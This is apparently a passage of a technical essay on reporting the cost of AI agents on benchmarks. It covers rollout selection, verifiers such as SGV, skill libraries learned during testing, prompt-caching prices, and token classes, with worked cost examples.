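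The choice of judge can matter more than the number of rollouts. With GPT-5 Mini, using WebJudge to select among ten rollouts gained 0.6 points over a single rollout, while using Agent S3's own judge gained 10.4. A report that gives the number of rollouts but not the selection rule therefore omits what determined how much the extra rollouts improved the score.

"Ten runs" can also mean either repeats that are averaged or attempts from which one is selected. The 62.6% for GPT-5 is an average over ten runs, repeated to make the figure more reliable, so getting that performance means paying for only one rollout per task. Getting 69.9% means paying for all ten. The cost per task should therefore include every run used for selection, but only the average cost of one run when the repeats are for averaging.

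Newer models have scored higher than Agent S3 without repeated attempts. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results for a revised version of OSWorld. As of August 2026, it lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% with the same 100-step limit and no multiple rollouts. The top entry, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, has 90.2%. The leaderboard shows the number of runs, the step limit and whether the agent used multiple rollouts, but not token use or dollar cost.

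On the successor benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, some developers now publish a cost or a time. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* leaderboard lists Simular's agent Sai at 73.0%, including partial credit, for $15.70 per task. Sai fully completed 28.25% of the tasks, so each completed task cost about $56. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Sai and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same, but a reader cannot tell which used less compute because one developer reports dollars and the other minutes.

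#### What to log

A cost report needs four records of attempts:

- *Attempts per task:* the number of rollouts the agent started on each task, since an average hides whether it retried mainly on the long ones.
- *Selection rule:* what picks the final attempt, what information it receives and how many tokens it uses.
- *Retries after crashes:* the tokens of both the crashed attempt and its replacement, with the cause of the crash.
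- *Discarded runs:* every run that the developer left out of the published result, with the reason.

The cause of a crash should determine where the wasted tokens are counted. They belong in the agent's total if its own software fails, because users will run into the same problem, and in a separate entry if the benchmark's website goes down. This distinction can be logged automatically. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) record which of six reasons ended each trial, with separate codes for a failure of the agent and a failure of the simulated customer.

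Kerboua and colleagues include retries in their WebArena-Pro costs, but they report only one total per agent. Running the coding agent OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 Max Prime cost $689, for example, and a reader cannot tell how much of that went to retries.

Discarded runs can distort the score as well as the cost. A developer who runs the whole benchmark three times and publishes only the best result has in effect used best-of-3 selection with the benchmark's own evaluator. The published cost would be a third of the real cost, and the published score would be partly due to luck.

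### How SGV checks an agent's work

Verification is meant to catch failures within one rollout. In a VisualWebArena run on the red-blanket task, the agent searched for "red blanket", opened the first result and added it to the cart without comparing prices. A model used to check the run still labeled it a success, and its output credited the agent with identifying the least expensive blanket. Andrade and colleagues call this tendency to approve flawed work agreement bias. Used as an ordinary verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected only 47% of the failed runs on VisualWebArena.

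SGV, short for Self-Grounded Verification, splits the check into two passes:

1. The model sees the task and the first screenshot, but nothing the agent did afterward. It describes how people usually accomplish such a task.
2. The model receives its own description and the full record of screenshots and actions. It labels the run a success, a partial success or a failure, and writes feedback for the agent.

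For the blanket, the second pass produced a verdict of partial success, with a note that the agent should have opened the category and sorted by price. Over all VisualWebArena runs, the verifier recognized 71% of failures, up from 47%, but accepted 84% of successful runs, down from 90%. Most of the improvement came from separating the description from the verdict. When Andrade and colleagues asked for both in a single prompt, accuracy rose only from 65% to 66%, compared with 76% for two separate passes.

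During the test, the verifier runs whenever the agent tries to stop. If it finds the task incomplete, its feedback goes into the agent's prompt and the agent continues, within a limit of 30 steps. Andrade and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for both the agent and the verifier, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Agent | Success rate | Tokens, relative to the base agent |
|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 45% | 1× |
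| With an ordinary verifier | 46% | 1.5× |
| With SGV | 54% | 2.2× |

The ordinary verifier increased token use by 50% and the success rate by one percentage point. SGV increased token use by 120% and the success rate by nine points, or about 82 tasks. Tokens per completed task rose by about 83% with SGV, so it is worth using when a failure costs the user more than the additional tokens do.

Some of the additional tokens have no effect on the score. SGV rejected runs that were already correct on 7.4% of the tasks. On most of these (6.6% of all tasks) the agent did more work and still succeeded, while on 0.8% it went on to fail. How often the verifier runs also affects token use, so a report should state when it runs. A version that checked every five steps scored 54.9%, compared with 54.0% for one that checked only at the end.

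### Testing the 2.2-fold estimate

Li and colleagues also put SGV's cost at 2.2 times that of a bare agent. They reason that SGV makes one rollout and that verification costs about 1.2 times as much as execution. The total matches Andrade and colleagues' token figures, but those figures don't establish this split between execution and verification. After a rejection, the agent reads more pages and takes more actions, and the tokens it uses count as execution. The additional 1.2 therefore includes the verifier's calls, the agent's further steps and any repeated checks.

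The ordinary verifier gives a rough idea of the split. It added 0.5 in total, including the agent's steps after a rejection, so checking a run once probably costs less than half as much as the run. SGV's first pass adds only a short prompt with the task and one screenshot, so much of the other 0.7 is probably extra work by the agent and repeated checks. The split matters to a developer who wants to save money with a cheaper verifier model, because that would reduce only the verifier's share.

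Li and colleagues' own agent, PANDO, has a similar problem. Its Reflector component checks the agent's progress with a model call about every three steps. Li and colleagues assign the Reflector to verification in the cost identity, but their formula for PANDO's execution cost includes the same calls, so anyone who filled in both terms would count them twice.

Absolute token counts for SGV vary even more than the split. Andrade and colleagues report 104 million tokens for a full VisualWebArena run with SGV on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, or about 114,000 per task. Li and colleagues measured 275,000 per task when they ran SGV with a Gemini Flash model themselves. They compare that figure with PANDO's 115,000 when they say PANDO uses 58% fewer tokens than SGV, but PANDO's count is almost the same as the one Andrade and colleagues report for SGV. However, SGV completed only 40% of the tasks on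 Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it used about 286,000 tokens per completed task, compared with 197,000 for PANDO.

#### More tokens than one agent, fewer than another

Andrade and colleagues also write that SGV used substantially fewer tokens than the previous best agent. This is compatible with a 2.2-fold increase, because the increase is relative to their own base agent and the saving is relative to the earlier search agents. The table compares SGV with six other agents, using token multiples from Andrade and colleagues for the first three comparisons and token counts from Li and colleagues for the last three.

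| SGV compared with | SGV's relative token use |
|---|---|
| Its own base agent | 2.2× |
| Tree Search | 0.45× |
| ExACT | 0.24× |
| GPT-5.2 with a text outline of the page | 2.1× |
| GPT-5.2 with marked screenshots, cheapest version | 1.2× |
| GPT-5.2 with marked screenshots, most expensive version | 0.95× |

Any of the three GPT-5.2 agents could serve as the bare agent in Li and colleagues' definition of overhead. Depending on the choice, SGV either more than doubles token use or reduces it by 5%. The fairest baseline for judging a verifier is the same agent and model with the verifier switched off. Developers who report overhead as a multiple should name the baseline and give its token count so that readers can compare the result with other agents.

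### The agent's verifier and the benchmark's evaluator

A verifier and an evaluator may both use a model that reads the run and returns a verdict, but only the verifier's verdict can change what the agent does next. The evaluator also often has information that the agent lacks, such as the product code of the right blanket. A model call counts toward the agent's cost if it would still happen when someone used the agent for their own shopping.

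Mixing the two up can inflate the score. Andrade and colleagues let an agent retry tasks in the style of Reflexion, writing down after each attempt what had gone wrong. When the benchmark's evaluator told the agent whether an attempt had succeeded, the success rate rose by up to 21 points over three rounds. With SGV as the verifier it rose by up to 10.4 points, and with the ordinary verifier it barely improved. The evaluator produced about twice the gain of SGV, the better of the two verifiers a real user could have, and added no verification cost to the agent's bill.

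#### A cheap evaluator

Judging in WebArena-Pro cost less than $4, which is at most about 2.4% of the cheapest coding-agent bill that Kerboua and colleagues list ($166) and 0.6% of the most expensive ($689). Wrongly adding it to the agent's cost would hardly change a comparison.

The cost is low partly because the evaluator uses a model only where simpler checks are not enough. Each task has a short list of criteria, such as whether a file with a certain name exists. A program first queries the website's database or looks for required words in the answer. If that does not show whether the criterion is met, another program examines the addresses the agent visited and the actions it took. If the result is still unclear, a judge model decides. The judge is Qwen 3.6 27B, an inexpensive open model that agreed with human annotators nearly as well as the more expensive models that Kerboua and colleagues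 tried.

#### An expensive evaluator

In the e-commerce study by Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, the evaluation used almost as many tokens as the agent. The agent is a shopping assistant that talks with a customer and searches a catalog through software tools, without a browser. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the customer and is also the main judge. The researchers tested eight open models in 160 conversations each.

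| Part of the test | Average tokens per conversation |
|---|---|
| Agent | 417,000 |
| Simulated customer | 257,000 |
| Judge | 90,000 |

The simulated customer and the judge together used 347,000 tokens per conversation. They cost $94 per run of 160 conversations, or $0.59 per conversation, which is more than 40 times WebArena-Pro's judging cost per task. The simulated customer rereads the conversation at every turn, and the judge rereads the finished conversation once for each of several questions, such as whether the agent invented product features.

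None of the $94 is part of the agent's cost, because in real use a customer would type the messages and nobody would do any grading. The agent models ran on the researchers' own hardware and have no dollar figure. The eight runs took a total of 53.3 hours of H100 GPU time, or about 2.5 minutes per conversation. A reader who looked only for dollar amounts could easily mistake the cost of the evaluation for the cost of the agent.

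The evaluation can still affect the agent's cost. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde observed that when the agent failed to find an item, the simulated customer sometimes gave an exact product name, which made the next search easy. Real customers often could not do that, so the agent might need more searches to help them. A report should therefore name the model that played the customer and list the evaluation cost separately for anyone who wants to repeat the test.

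Token use also varies widely between conversations. A few very long ones pull the agent's average up to 417,000 tokens, while the median conversation used about 146,000 tokens for general shopping. A cost report needs the average, because multiplying the median by the number of tasks does not give the total. The median is also useful as a sign of how many tokens a typical task uses.

### Skills learned during the test

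WALT prepares its tools before the test, but other agents build theirs from the test tasks. After each successful task, an agent called ASI writes small Python programs for steps that might recur. It tests them, and on the next task it can use the ones that work. The compute used to write and test these programs is induction cost.

PANDO uses the same idea but does more to maintain its routines. After sorting a list of products by price, for example, it can store the steps as a routine with a few keywords. When a later task contains those keywords, the agent can run the routine without needing a model to work out each click. PANDO merges routines that differ only in direction, such as finding the cheapest and the most expensive item. It also tracks how often each routine works and blacklists those that fail repeatedly. Over the 910 VisualWebArena tasks, PANDO learned 47 routines and blacklisted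 15 of them. The compute for those 15 still counts toward induction, just as failed tools count toward WALT's discovery cost.

#### Cost falls as the run goes on

When an agent learns skills during the test, the learning adds cost early and the benefits come later, so its cost per task changes. Li and colleagues report PANDO's results for four blocks of tasks. The table adds the cumulative average at the end of each block.

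| Tasks | Tokens per task in the block | Average since the first task | Success rate in the block | Tasks that used a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 143,000 | 143,000 | 50.5% | 18.2% |
| 101–300 | 124,000 | 130,000 | 56.8% | 33.6% |
| 301–600 | 112,000 | 121,000 | 59.2% | 47.1% |
| 601–910 | 103,000 | 115,000 | 61.0% | 58.4% |

Tokens per task fell 28% from the first block to the last. Because the success rate rose too, tokens per completed task fell about 40%, from 283,000 to 169,000. The tasks were in random order, so the later ones are unlikely to have been easier. Li and colleagues also found that steps with a stored routine used 41,000 fewer tokens on average than comparable steps without one. Testing whether the same tokens would have achieved more without a skill library requires a matched budget.

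PANDO's headline figure of 115,000 tokens per task is therefore specific to a run of 910 tasks. On a 100-task benchmark, the same agent would use about 24% more tokens per task and have a success rate almost 8 points lower. Someone with 20 tasks should expect to use at least as many tokens per task as in the first block, while the last block is a better guide for someone with thousands of similar tasks. A reader can recalculate discovery cost for a different number of tasks, but no simple formula gives the effect of learning, so a report needs figures for each block.

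#### Task order and the starting library

Li and colleagues shuffled the tasks once and kept that order. If they had grouped the tasks by website, PANDO would have had to start learning again at each new site, and routines for the last site would have had fewer tasks in which to be useful. But grouping could also have helped by making a new routine useful on the very next task, so the overall effect on cost is hard to predict.

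A second run in scrambled order had a success rate of 57.9%, compared with 58.3% for the main run. In another run, 16 copies of the agent worked in parallel with a shared library and reached 58.1% in 3.1 hours instead of 48.2. These results suggest that the choice of mixed order has little effect on the success rate. They provide little evidence about tasks grouped by site, or about a user who does the same kind of task all week. A developer should publish the order, or at least the random seed, and report tokens for more than one order.

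The report should also state how the agent decides which tasks to learn from. If the agent relies on the benchmark's evaluator, it has the same unrealistic advantage as the agent in the Reflexion experiment. If it uses its own model to decide, those calls count as verification cost. The token total should explicitly include the calls that create skills. Li and colleagues' definition of a step covers calls by the planner, the Reflector and the component that acts on pages, but does not mention the component that learns.

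The starting contents of the library can matter as much as the number of tasks. In a separate test on 300 VisualWebArena tasks, PANDO used 117,000 tokens per task and completed 59.0%. Over the first 300 tasks of the full run, it used 130,000 tokens per task and completed 54.7%. The 300-task set may have been easier, or the library may already have contained skills from an earlier run. A developer can rule out the second explanation by resetting the library before every test and reporting the reset. If the agent keeps skills from an earlier pass over the benchmark, the tokens from that pass count toward discovery cost.

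## Reporting cache use, token types and prices

An agent's cost depends on the types of tokens it uses as well as the total number. Providers charge several times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, and they give a large discount on input they have processed recently. Two agents that both use 100,000 tokens per task can therefore have very different bills.

### How prompt caching works

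When a language model reads a prompt, it calculates a set of numbers for each token, which it uses when processing later tokens. These numbers depend only on the token and the text before it. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the numbers for that part are the same, so the provider can store them and reuse them instead of calculating them again. This is called prompt caching, and the repeated beginning of the prompt is called the prefix.

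Web agents benefit because they send much of the same text at every step. In the red blanket task, caching works as follows:

1. The first prompt contains the instructions, the tool descriptions, the task and the shop's front page. The provider processes all of it and stores the results.
2. The model responds with an action, such as opening a category. The scaffold adds the action and the new page to the end of the prompt.
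3. On the second call, the provider looks for the longest stored prefix that matches the new prompt. It loads the stored numbers and processes only the tokens that follow.
4. The model generates its next action as usual.

OpenAI explains that its prompt cache holds intermediate calculations, not answers, and that the model still has to generate a new response each time, so the developer still pays for the output. A stored answer replaces a whole model call, and one of WALT's website tools can replace several. A cost report should list cache reads as discounted tokens under whichever term the call belongs to. A stored answer or tool may use no tokens when the agent needs it, so the report has to count, under discovery or induction, the compute that produced it.

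### Current prices and expiry times

The table gives the rules in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and in OpenAI's guide as of late 2026. Prices are multiples of the model's ordinary input price.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Cache read | 0.1× for most models, 0.05× for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 0.025× for Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | 0.1× for most models, 0.05× for four newer ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra |
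| Cache write | 1.25× for 5 minutes, 2× for 1 hour | 1.25× for 30 minutes, 2.5× for 12 hours |
| Shortest prompt it can cache | 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model | 1,024 tokens |
| Default setting | Off in the standard interface until the developer requests it | On |

The charge for writing to the cache replaces the ordinary input price rather than adding to it. At the usual rates, sending the same prefix ten times with caching costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the ordinary price of sending it once, compared with 10 times without caching.

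Each use of a five-minute entry renews it at no extra charge. Anthropic counts the five minutes from the start of a request, so if the model takes four minutes to respond, the next request has to start within about a minute of the response. OpenAI's times are minimums.

For Claude models on its platform, Google Cloud says that cached input lasts five minutes, cache writes cost 25% more than ordinary input, and cache reads cost 90% less. These rules do not cover Google's own Gemini models, so they cannot be used to price SGV, which runs on Gemini. Developers should use the rates of the company that bills them, since the same model can have different prices on different platforms.

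### The cached-token share

The cached-token share is the fraction of prompt tokens that the provider served from its cache:

$$U = \frac{\text{cached prompt tokens}}{\text{all prompt tokens}}$$

Both numbers are totals over all model calls. Averaging the percentages of individual calls gives short calls too much weight. For example, if one call reads none of its 10,000 prompt tokens from the cache and another reads 81,000 of its 90,000, the overall share is 81%, but the average of the two percentages is 45%.

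Li and colleagues measured the share for every agent they ran on VisualWebArena. These are five of them:

| Agent | Tokens per task | Cached share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with a text outline of the page | 132,000 | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with marked screenshots (most expensive version) | 290,000 | 64.2% |
| WALT (rerun) | 294,000 | 38.6% |
| SGV | 275,000 | 45.1% |
| PANDO | 115,000 | 72.4% |

An agent with a high cached share is not necessarily efficient. The screenshot agent in the table uses more than twice as many tokens as the text agent, but most of them are repeats. If nearly all of these tokens are input, both agents send a similar number of uncached tokens per task, about 104,000 and 124,000. The cached share and the token count together help in calculating cost, but the share alone is not a sound basis for ranking agents.

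#### Why long runs depend on caching

Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions and each page adds 9,000. If the agent keeps every page in its prompt, ten steps use 595,000 prompt tokens. Only 100,000 of these are new, so up to 83% can be cached. If the agent keeps only the current page, ten steps use 190,000 prompt tokens, and at most 47% can be cached because only the instructions repeat.

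Without caching, input for the agent that keeps every page would cost 3.1 times as much. With cache reads priced at 0.1× the base input rate and cache writes at 1.25×, it costs about 1.6 times as much. Caching therefore makes a long memory much more affordable, and comparing token totals overstates its price.

According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, its browser tools add about 6,600 input tokens of fixed text to every request. For a task with 11 calls, that adds up to about 72,600 tokens, not counting the pages the agent reads. At the usual rates, caching cuts the cost of those tokens by about 80%.

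Repeated history can still make up most of the cost, even though cache reads are discounted. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that cache reads made up 82.4% of the total cost of long agent runs.

#### What breaks the cache

A change anywhere in the prompt makes the stored results after that point unusable. The common causes are:

- *Changing text near the beginning.* A timestamp at the top of the instructions means that almost nothing matches on the next call.
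- *New tools.* Anthropic places tool descriptions before everything else, so changing one of them invalidates the whole cache. This affects agents that create tools during the test.
- *Edited history.* Deleting or summarizing old pages forces the provider to process the text after the edit again.
- *Delays.* A slow website or a long pause between tasks can outlast the cache.
- *Routing.* OpenAI keeps cached results on individual machines, and under heavy traffic a request may go to a machine that does not have them.

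Editing an agent's history can raise its cost even when it shortens the prompt. Fu and colleagues ran the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 100 tasks, four times each, with up to 100 rounds per run. Keeping only the latest 12 rounds of tool results cost 1.85 times as much as keeping everything. Summarizing the history whenever it reached 48,000 tokens lowered the cost by about 7% but reduced accuracy by 5 percentage points. A report that gave only token totals would probably have made the trimmed version look cheaper.

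PANDO's prompt starts with the instructions, followed by an index of learned skills, the history and the current page. Adding a skill changes the index, so the cache can't be reused from that point on. The cached share rose from 62.0% in the first 100 tasks to 76.0% in the last 310, as the skill library became more stable.

Li and colleagues tested twice how much this cache-friendly layout helped, and the results are hard to reconcile. In the first test, the layout raised the cached share from 70.7% to 72.0% and cut tokens per task from 121,000 to 117,000, which should lower the cost of input by about 6%. In the second, it cut the cost per task by 39%, from $0.210 to $0.128. The tests added PANDO's components in different orders, which may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues do not report cached shares or token counts for the second test, so readers cannot check where the saving came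 from.

### A worked example

The example task uses 100,000 prompt tokens and 2,000 output tokens, on a model that charges $3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output tokens and $0.30 per million cached tokens. The cached shares in the table are roughly those of SGV and PANDO.

| Cached share | Uncached input | Cached input | Output | Total | Total with write charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
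| 0% | $0.3000 | $0 | $0.0300 | $0.3300 | $0.4050 |
| 45% | $0.1650 | $0.0135 | $0.0300 | $0.2085 | $0.2498 |
| 72% | $0.0840 | $0.0216 | $0.0300 | $0.1356 | $0.1566 |

Every row has the same token count, but the total without write charges falls from $0.33 to about $0.14. If a paper reported only "102,000 tokens per task", readers could not tell these cases apart.

The last column assumes that the provider stores all uncached input and charges 1.25 times the ordinary price for it. With a cached share of 0%, caching makes the task more expensive, because the developer pays to store text that no later call reuses. At these rates, caching saves money only if the cached share is above about 22%.

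Output also accounts for more of the total cost as the cached share rises, from 9% in the first row to 22% in the last, before write charges. Some papers omit output altogether. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of a web agent from input tokens alone, at one flat price per model with no cache discount.

### Token classes to log

A developer needs five token counts to reconstruct a bill. The prices are those of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

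| Token class | What it contains | Price per million |
|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | Prompt tokens that the provider processes but does not store | $3.00 |
| Cache write | Prompt tokens that the provider processes and stores | $3.75 for 5 minutes, $6.00 for 1 hour |
| Cache read | Prompt tokens that the provider loads from its cache | $0.30 |
| Output | The model's visible response, such as the next action | $15.00 |
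| Reasoning | Text that the model generates for itself before it responds | $15.00, as output |

The cost of a run is the sum of each count multiplied by its price. Developers should record these counts separately for each model and each term of the cost identity, because an agent may use an expensive model for planning and a cheap one for clicking.

Providers name and group these counts differently, which can easily lead to errors. In an example usage record from Anthropic, a request has 105 input tokens, 7,123 cache-read tokens and 7,345 cache-write tokens. These counts do not overlap, so the prompt has 14,573 tokens, 49% of them read from the cache. In a similar record from OpenAI, the prompt has 2,006 tokens, of which 1,920 came from the cache. This prompt count already includes the cached tokens, so adding them again would nearly double it.

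Reasoning tokens cause a similar problem. OpenAI includes them in the output count, but Li and colleagues add prompt, output and reasoning tokens to get their totals. If they used OpenAI's output counts unchanged, they counted reasoning tokens twice. Their log also has no field for cache writes, so their published counts do not show how much it cost to write PANDO's prompts to the cache.

### Testing the $43.7 discovery bill

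The same arithmetic can be used to check Li and colleagues' estimate of the cost of building WALT's tools. They based it on 14.2 million input tokens, 2.1 million output tokens and the prices of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic charges the same for Claude Sonnet 4, so the cost is the same whichever of the two models WALT used.

| Assumption | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $42.6 | $31.5 | $74.1 |
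| All input read from the cache | $4.3 | $31.5 | $35.8 |
| Li and colleagues' figure | $12.2 (implied) | $31.5 | $43.7 |

For the total to be $43.7, the input must have cost $12.2. Setting 42.6 × (1 − 0.9*U*) equal to 12.2 gives a cached share, *U*, of about 79%. Since the published token counts are rounded, any share from 77% to 81% would fit. If the provider charged the cache-write rate for all the uncached input, the share would have to be about 84%.

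Li and colleagues do not state a cached share for discovery. The only share they give for WALT is the 38.6% they measured when they ran it on the benchmark, and at that rate discovery would have cost about $59. Discovery may well have had a higher share, because WALT repeats similar steps on the same site. The estimate of $43.7 could also contain an error. The input alone costs $42.6 without caching, so leaving out the output would give a close but not exact match.

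Until someone publishes the cache counts, it is safest to say that discovery cost between $36 and $74 before write charges, or $0.36 to $0.74 per task over a 100-task test. The $43.7 figure is a reasonable estimate, but not a measured bill.

### Actual or cache-neutral cost

The actual cost is the cost of the tokens as the provider recorded them, including its discounts and write charges. The cache-neutral cost is what the run would cost if every input token were charged at the ordinary price, whether or not it came from the cache.

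The actual cost is closer to what a user would pay, and it reflects the savings when developers design their prompts for reuse. However, it depends partly on luck. A run that starts just after another may use instructions already in the cache, while an identical run an hour later is charged for them in full. The cache-neutral cost avoids this problem and needs only two token counts, so readers can often calculate it for older papers, but it can greatly exaggerate the cost of an agent with a long, stable prompt.

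Choosing between actual and cache-neutral cost can considerably change the size of an advantage. For example, PANDO uses 58% fewer tokens than SGV. If both agents ran on the same model with cache reads priced at 0.1× the normal input rate, and nearly all their tokens were input, PANDO's actual cost would be about 75% lower because a larger share of its tokens is cached. Both percentages are valid, but the first measures only token use, while the second also reflects cache discounts. A report should give both costs and the token counts behind them, with the cache-neutral cost as the main figure when cache data for a rival agent are missing.

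#### A cache-adjusted cost

A third option is to correct only for chance differences in the starting state. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, July 2026) takes this approach. It tests whether an agent becomes cheaper when its only tool is execute_code, which runs Python and shell commands in a continuing session. It compares this setup with giving the agent its full set of tools, or only the command line and file-reading tools.

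Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 software-repair tasks. They attempted every task three times with each set of tools, for about 3,500 runs in total.

They adjust the prices so that a run is not penalized for starting with an empty cache. For each set of tools, they find the median number of tokens read from the cache on the first model call, across all runs. This is roughly the length of the instructions and tool descriptions. If a run read fewer tokens from the cache on its first call, they price it as if it had read the median number.

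If the instructions and tool descriptions have 15,000 tokens, reading them from the cache instead of as ordinary input would save about $0.04 at Claude Sonnet 4.6 prices. In the computation tasks with Claude Code, the median difference between execute_code and its cheapest alternative was only $0.023 per task. Differences in the cache's starting state could easily hide an effect of that size on a single task.

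The table shows the cost with execute_code compared with the cheapest alternative. The cache-neutral figures charge every token at the full price.

| Tasks | Agent | Cache-adjusted | Cache-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | −24.6% | −24.4% |
| Computation | Codex | −6.7% | changes with the method |
| Software repair | Claude Code | +14.4% | still more expensive |
| Software repair | Codex | −19.9% | −17.8% |

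Only the savings of 24.6% and 19.9% were statistically significant, and both remained so in the cache-neutral calculation. Success rates did not differ significantly in any comparison. Calculating cost both ways is a good model for web-agent papers, because a saving that holds under two ways of pricing the cache is unlikely to come from the cache alone.

Yang and colleagues do not make clear whether their cost adjustment discounted cache reads later in a run. They write in one place that they start by charging every token at the full price, but elsewhere they include the cached-input price among their rates. Anyone who uses an adjusted cost should publish the exact formula and the unadjusted token counts.

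Yang and colleagues chose this method because they found no documented way to force either provider to ignore its cache. That has partly changed, because for GPT-5.6 and later, OpenAI's explicit mode uses the cache only if the developer marks part of the prompt for storage. Developers who call Anthropic's standard interface directly can leave caching off. These options may not apply to finished products such as Claude Code, which manage their own requests.

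#### Shorter instructions with no saving

Another July 2026 study, *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (Xu and Wu, 2026), shows how far token counts and bills can diverge. Xu and Wu tested whether shorter skills make an agent cheaper. People had prepared these skills in advance as written instructions for a type of task. The original skills averaged 4,550 tokens, and the shortened versions averaged 2,080 to 3,566.

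The experiment used 40 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that includes office, science and software work. It compared ten combinations of skill version and model, with three runs per task for each combination, or 1,200 runs in total. GPT-5.4 mini was the small model and GPT-5.5 the large one. The table shows five of the ten combinations, with costs per task.

| Skill and model | Total tokens | Actual cost | Cache-neutral cost |
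|---|---|---|---|
| No skill, small model | 47,435 | $0.0078 | $0.0374 |
| Original, small model | 47,529 | $0.0062 | $0.0370 |
| Shortened by a program, small model | 46,089 | $0.0066 | $0.0363 |
| Original, large model | 41,532 | $0.0406 | $0.2125 |
| Rewritten by the large model, large model | 42,183 | $0.0347 | $0.2158 |

Over all runs, 95% of the input came from the cache. The skill is near the beginning of the prompt, so it is billed at the discounted rate on almost every call, and removing a thousand tokens from it saves very little. Every shortened version cost slightly more than the original on the small model, but the rewritten skill was about 15% cheaper on the large model. The conclusion in the paper's title therefore does not hold for every combination of model and skill version.

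Both pricing methods are misleading here. The cache-neutral cost is about six times the actual cost for the small model with the original skill, so it is a poor guide to a user's bill. The actual cost is 26% higher without a skill than with one, although the two use almost the same number of tokens. Xu and Wu attribute this gap to caching. A difference of about four percentage points in the cached share would be enough to cause most of it. Their totals do not show whether the skill made the prompts more reusable or whether more of the input in those runs happened to be in the cache.

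The choice of model affected cost much more. With the original skill, the large model used 13% fewer tokens than the small one but cost 6.5 times as much.

### Warm starts and parallel runs

A cache is warm if it already contains the beginning of the prompt and cold if it does not. Li and colleagues report that PANDO's cost fell from $0.164 on the first task, with a cold cache and only its starting skills, to $0.062 on the last. The cache warmed up and the skill library grew during the run, so this drop cannot be credited to learning alone. A developer could separate the effects by running the agent once with the final skill library and a cold cache.

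Warm starts are easy to create by accident. If a developer runs a benchmark twice in quick succession, the second run may start with a cache whose cost was charged to the first. Someone who uses the agent once a day would start cold every time. Reports should therefore state whether the cache was cold at the start and how much time passed between tasks.

OpenAI also lets developers load a prompt into the cache without generating a response. This shortens the wait for the first answer, but the developer still pays to store the prompt. If the developer does this before the first scored task, the charge is part of the discovery cost.

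Running tasks in parallel can make caching more or less effective. Anthropic makes a stored prefix available only after the first response has started. If 16 copies of an agent start at the same moment, all 16 may have to store the same instructions, which would bring the total to 20 times the ordinary price of processing them once. If one copy starts first and the others wait for its response to begin, the total is 1.25 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.75 times that price. After the start, parallel copies may save money because their frequent requests keep the shared instructions from expiring.

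Li and colleagues do not report the cost or cached share of PANDO's run with 16 parallel copies, so readers cannot tell how running in parallel affects the cost. Developers who publish a cost from a sequential run and a time from a parallel one should say that the two figures come from different runs.

### Self-hosted models without a price

A model that runs on a developer's own hardware has no price per token, but running it still costs money. *FocusAgent* omits this cost in one comparison. One of the rival agents uses a second model to select relevant parts of each page. With a commercial OpenAI model doing the selection, the agent cost $24.7 and the selection $0.9, for a total of $25.6. With an open model on the researchers' own hardware, the table lists the selection as "N/A" and the total as $24.1. The second total is 6% lower, partly because it leaves out the cost of the selection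 model.

The same table also uses "N/A" for a keyword search that needs no model and whose cost is close to zero. A report should write "not measured" for a cost that exists but is unknown, and use zero only for a negligible cost.

Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, propose measuring power, energy, output tokens and time when a model runs locally. They split the energy of a run into three parts:

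$$E_{\text{run}} = P_{\text{idle}}\,T + \Delta P_{\text{dec}}\,t_{\text{dec}} + \Delta P_{\text{pre}}\,t_{\text{pre}}$$

- $P_{\text{idle}}\,T$ is the energy the device would use while idle for the whole run, including the time it waits for a simulation or a website.
- $\Delta P_{\text{dec}}\,t_{\text{dec}}$ is the additional energy for generating output.
- $\Delta P_{\text{pre}}\,t_{\text{pre}}$ is the additional energy for reading new input.

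Input tokens are a poor measure of energy use on a local server. The server can cache the results for a repeated prefix, as commercial providers do, so the prompt counts include many tokens that the device does not reprocess. The cached share is therefore worth reporting even when cached tokens are not discounted.

Failed runs also use energy. If a run succeeds with probability *p*, the expected energy per completed task is the energy of a successful run plus (1 − *p*)/*p* times the energy of a failed one. If a successful run uses 100 watt-hours and a failed run uses 150, a completed task takes 250 watt-hours on average at a 50% success rate and 550 at 25%. This assumes that someone notices each failure and starts again.

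To compare the cost of a local model with that of a commercial one, a developer can multiply the local model's processor time by a rental price. At an assumed $2 per hour, the H100 time in the e-commerce study costs about $0.08 per conversation. The report should state the rental price, the hardware and how many tasks ran at the same time, because a processor that serves several agents at once costs less per task.

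### Price changes

Prices can change between the experiment and the time someone reads about it. An earlier OpenAI guide, *Prompt Caching 201*, said caching had "no additional fees", but OpenAI now charges for cache writes on GPT-5.6 and later. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* listed cache reads at 0.1 times the input price for every model, but Anthropic now charges half or a quarter of that rate for some newer models.

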